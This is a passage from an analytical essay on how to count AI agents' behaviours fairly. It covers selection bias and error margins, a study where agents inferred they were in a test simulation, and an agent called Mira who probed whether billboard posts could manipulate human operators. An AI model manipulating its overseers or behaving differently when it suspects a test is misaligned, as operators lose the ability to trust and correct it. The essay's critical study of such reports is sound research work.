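Finally, the researcher publishes the four best.

| What a reader counts | Character acts | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every continuation | 32 | 320 | 10% |
| The one kept from each session | 23 | 40 | About 57% |
| The published ones | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Someone who reads only the four published transcripts will conclude that characters always act on the discovery, even though the researcher invented nothing and did not hide any failures on purpose.

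Selection can also make a character look determined. Suppose that once she has acted, she acts again in 40 percent of continuations, and the researcher generates two and picks in the same way. The chance that she acts in at least one of them is 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent. Without selection, she would act at both steps in 0.10 × 0.40, or 4 percent, of stories. With selection, she does so in 0.57 × 0.64, or about 36 percent. The reader sees a persistent heroine, but much of that persistence comes from the researcher's choices. janus used the same kind of selection over many more steps to make the Harry Potter chapter with Loom.

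The remedy is dull. Fix the prompt and the number of runs in advance, keep every result, and decide what counts as a move before reading them. If a character acts in 20 of 200 independent runs, the rate is 10 percent, with a margin of error of roughly:

2 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.04

The true figure is probably between 6 and 14 percent. With four runs, the margin would be too wide to be useful.

### Three reports in 672 episodes

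Researchers have begun to publish counts of this kind. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) put agents in charge of keeping people alive in a simulated habitat. In early trials the agents worked out that they were in a simulation, taking details such as placeholder names as evidence of a test. The researchers added realistic dates and made the clock advance slightly with every tool call. They also dealt with faults such as crew members briefly disappearing from their compartments, as Lynch disappears from Hall's world.

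After these repairs, the words "simulation", "simulator" and "simulated" appeared in the agents' reports in only three of 672 episodes. In one, the agent was repeating an attacker's statement that the crew roster was simulated. In the other two, the agents refused to go along with the attacker, one because the plant was behaving in a physically consistent way. None of the three said it was in a simulation, so a word search would give a rate of 0.4 percent for a move that no agent made.

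By a standard rule of thumb, a count of zero in *n* independent runs means the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is also 0.4 percent. A more serious limit is that the researchers had used the agents' reports to judge whether the repairs worked. They improved the habitat until the agents stopped calling it a simulation, so the low rate describes this habitat and is weak evidence of how suspicious the agents are in general. The researchers also warn that an agent may have doubts it leaves out of its reports.

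### Mira's messages to the people outside

Mira, the behaviour analyst in Emergence World, tested whether her billboard posts could manipulate the human operators. Her story is a good recent case for the whole procedure. Her prompt, which Akkil and colleagues printed, suggests that she was instructed to do nearly every part of this, though a retelling at alphai.cz (2026) adds that "No one instructed her to do this".

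Mira's role was to set up trust tests, "spread strategic information" and build a model of behaviour "accurate enough to engineer specific outcomes". Every agent's instructions listed reading and posting on the billboard as the first civic duty, and posting there also restored Influence, one of the four needs each agent had to look after. The instructions promised "many secrets to uncover in Emergence World and beyond". They also warned agents that nobody would see their final text response, so an agent who wanted an audience had to use a tool such as the billboard. Mira added the idea of aiming the tests at the operators, whom the prompt doesn't mention.

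The same check applies to the company's broader conclusion, quoted in Fortune (2026), that agents "begin exploring the boundaries" of their environments over long periods. Every agent's prompt included instructions to explore the city and visit every place the agent had not yet seen.

The second step is to find out which Mira this was. All five towns had one, and the company ran each configuration several times, so there were at least five Miras and probably many more. Emergence AI doesn't say in its report where the billboard tests took place. It says an agent called Mira later cast the deciding vote for her own removal, and alphai.cz treats her as the same one. All ten agents survived the published run of the all-Gemini town, so she may have lived in the mixed town, where she also ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The story is then about one of several Miras, and it reached the public because it was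 the strangest.

The post's label depends on its wording, which the company has not published. The post would count as addressing the makers if it asked the operators a question, and also as testing the world if it tried to provoke a visible reaction. Mira's job description closely matches what she did, so there is little need to look for a source in a novel.

It is also unclear whether the tests had any consequences. The report attributes Mira's vote to a breakdown in governance and in her relationships, and quotes her diary, where she called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Neither the company nor alphai.cz mentions her drawing a conclusion about the operators or acting on one.

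To estimate a rate, it is better to count episodes than posts. When Akkil and colleagues had a language model flag deception in the logs, one false claim sent to five agents produced five flags, and the 29 flags in the all-Claude town came from about six episodes. Likewise, if Mira posted the same test on five days, that would count as one episode. Checking flags against the town's records also reduced the mixed town's total from 28 to 12. The mixed town's billboard received only 149 posts in the published run, and the company has released the logs, so one person could label every post in an afternoon.
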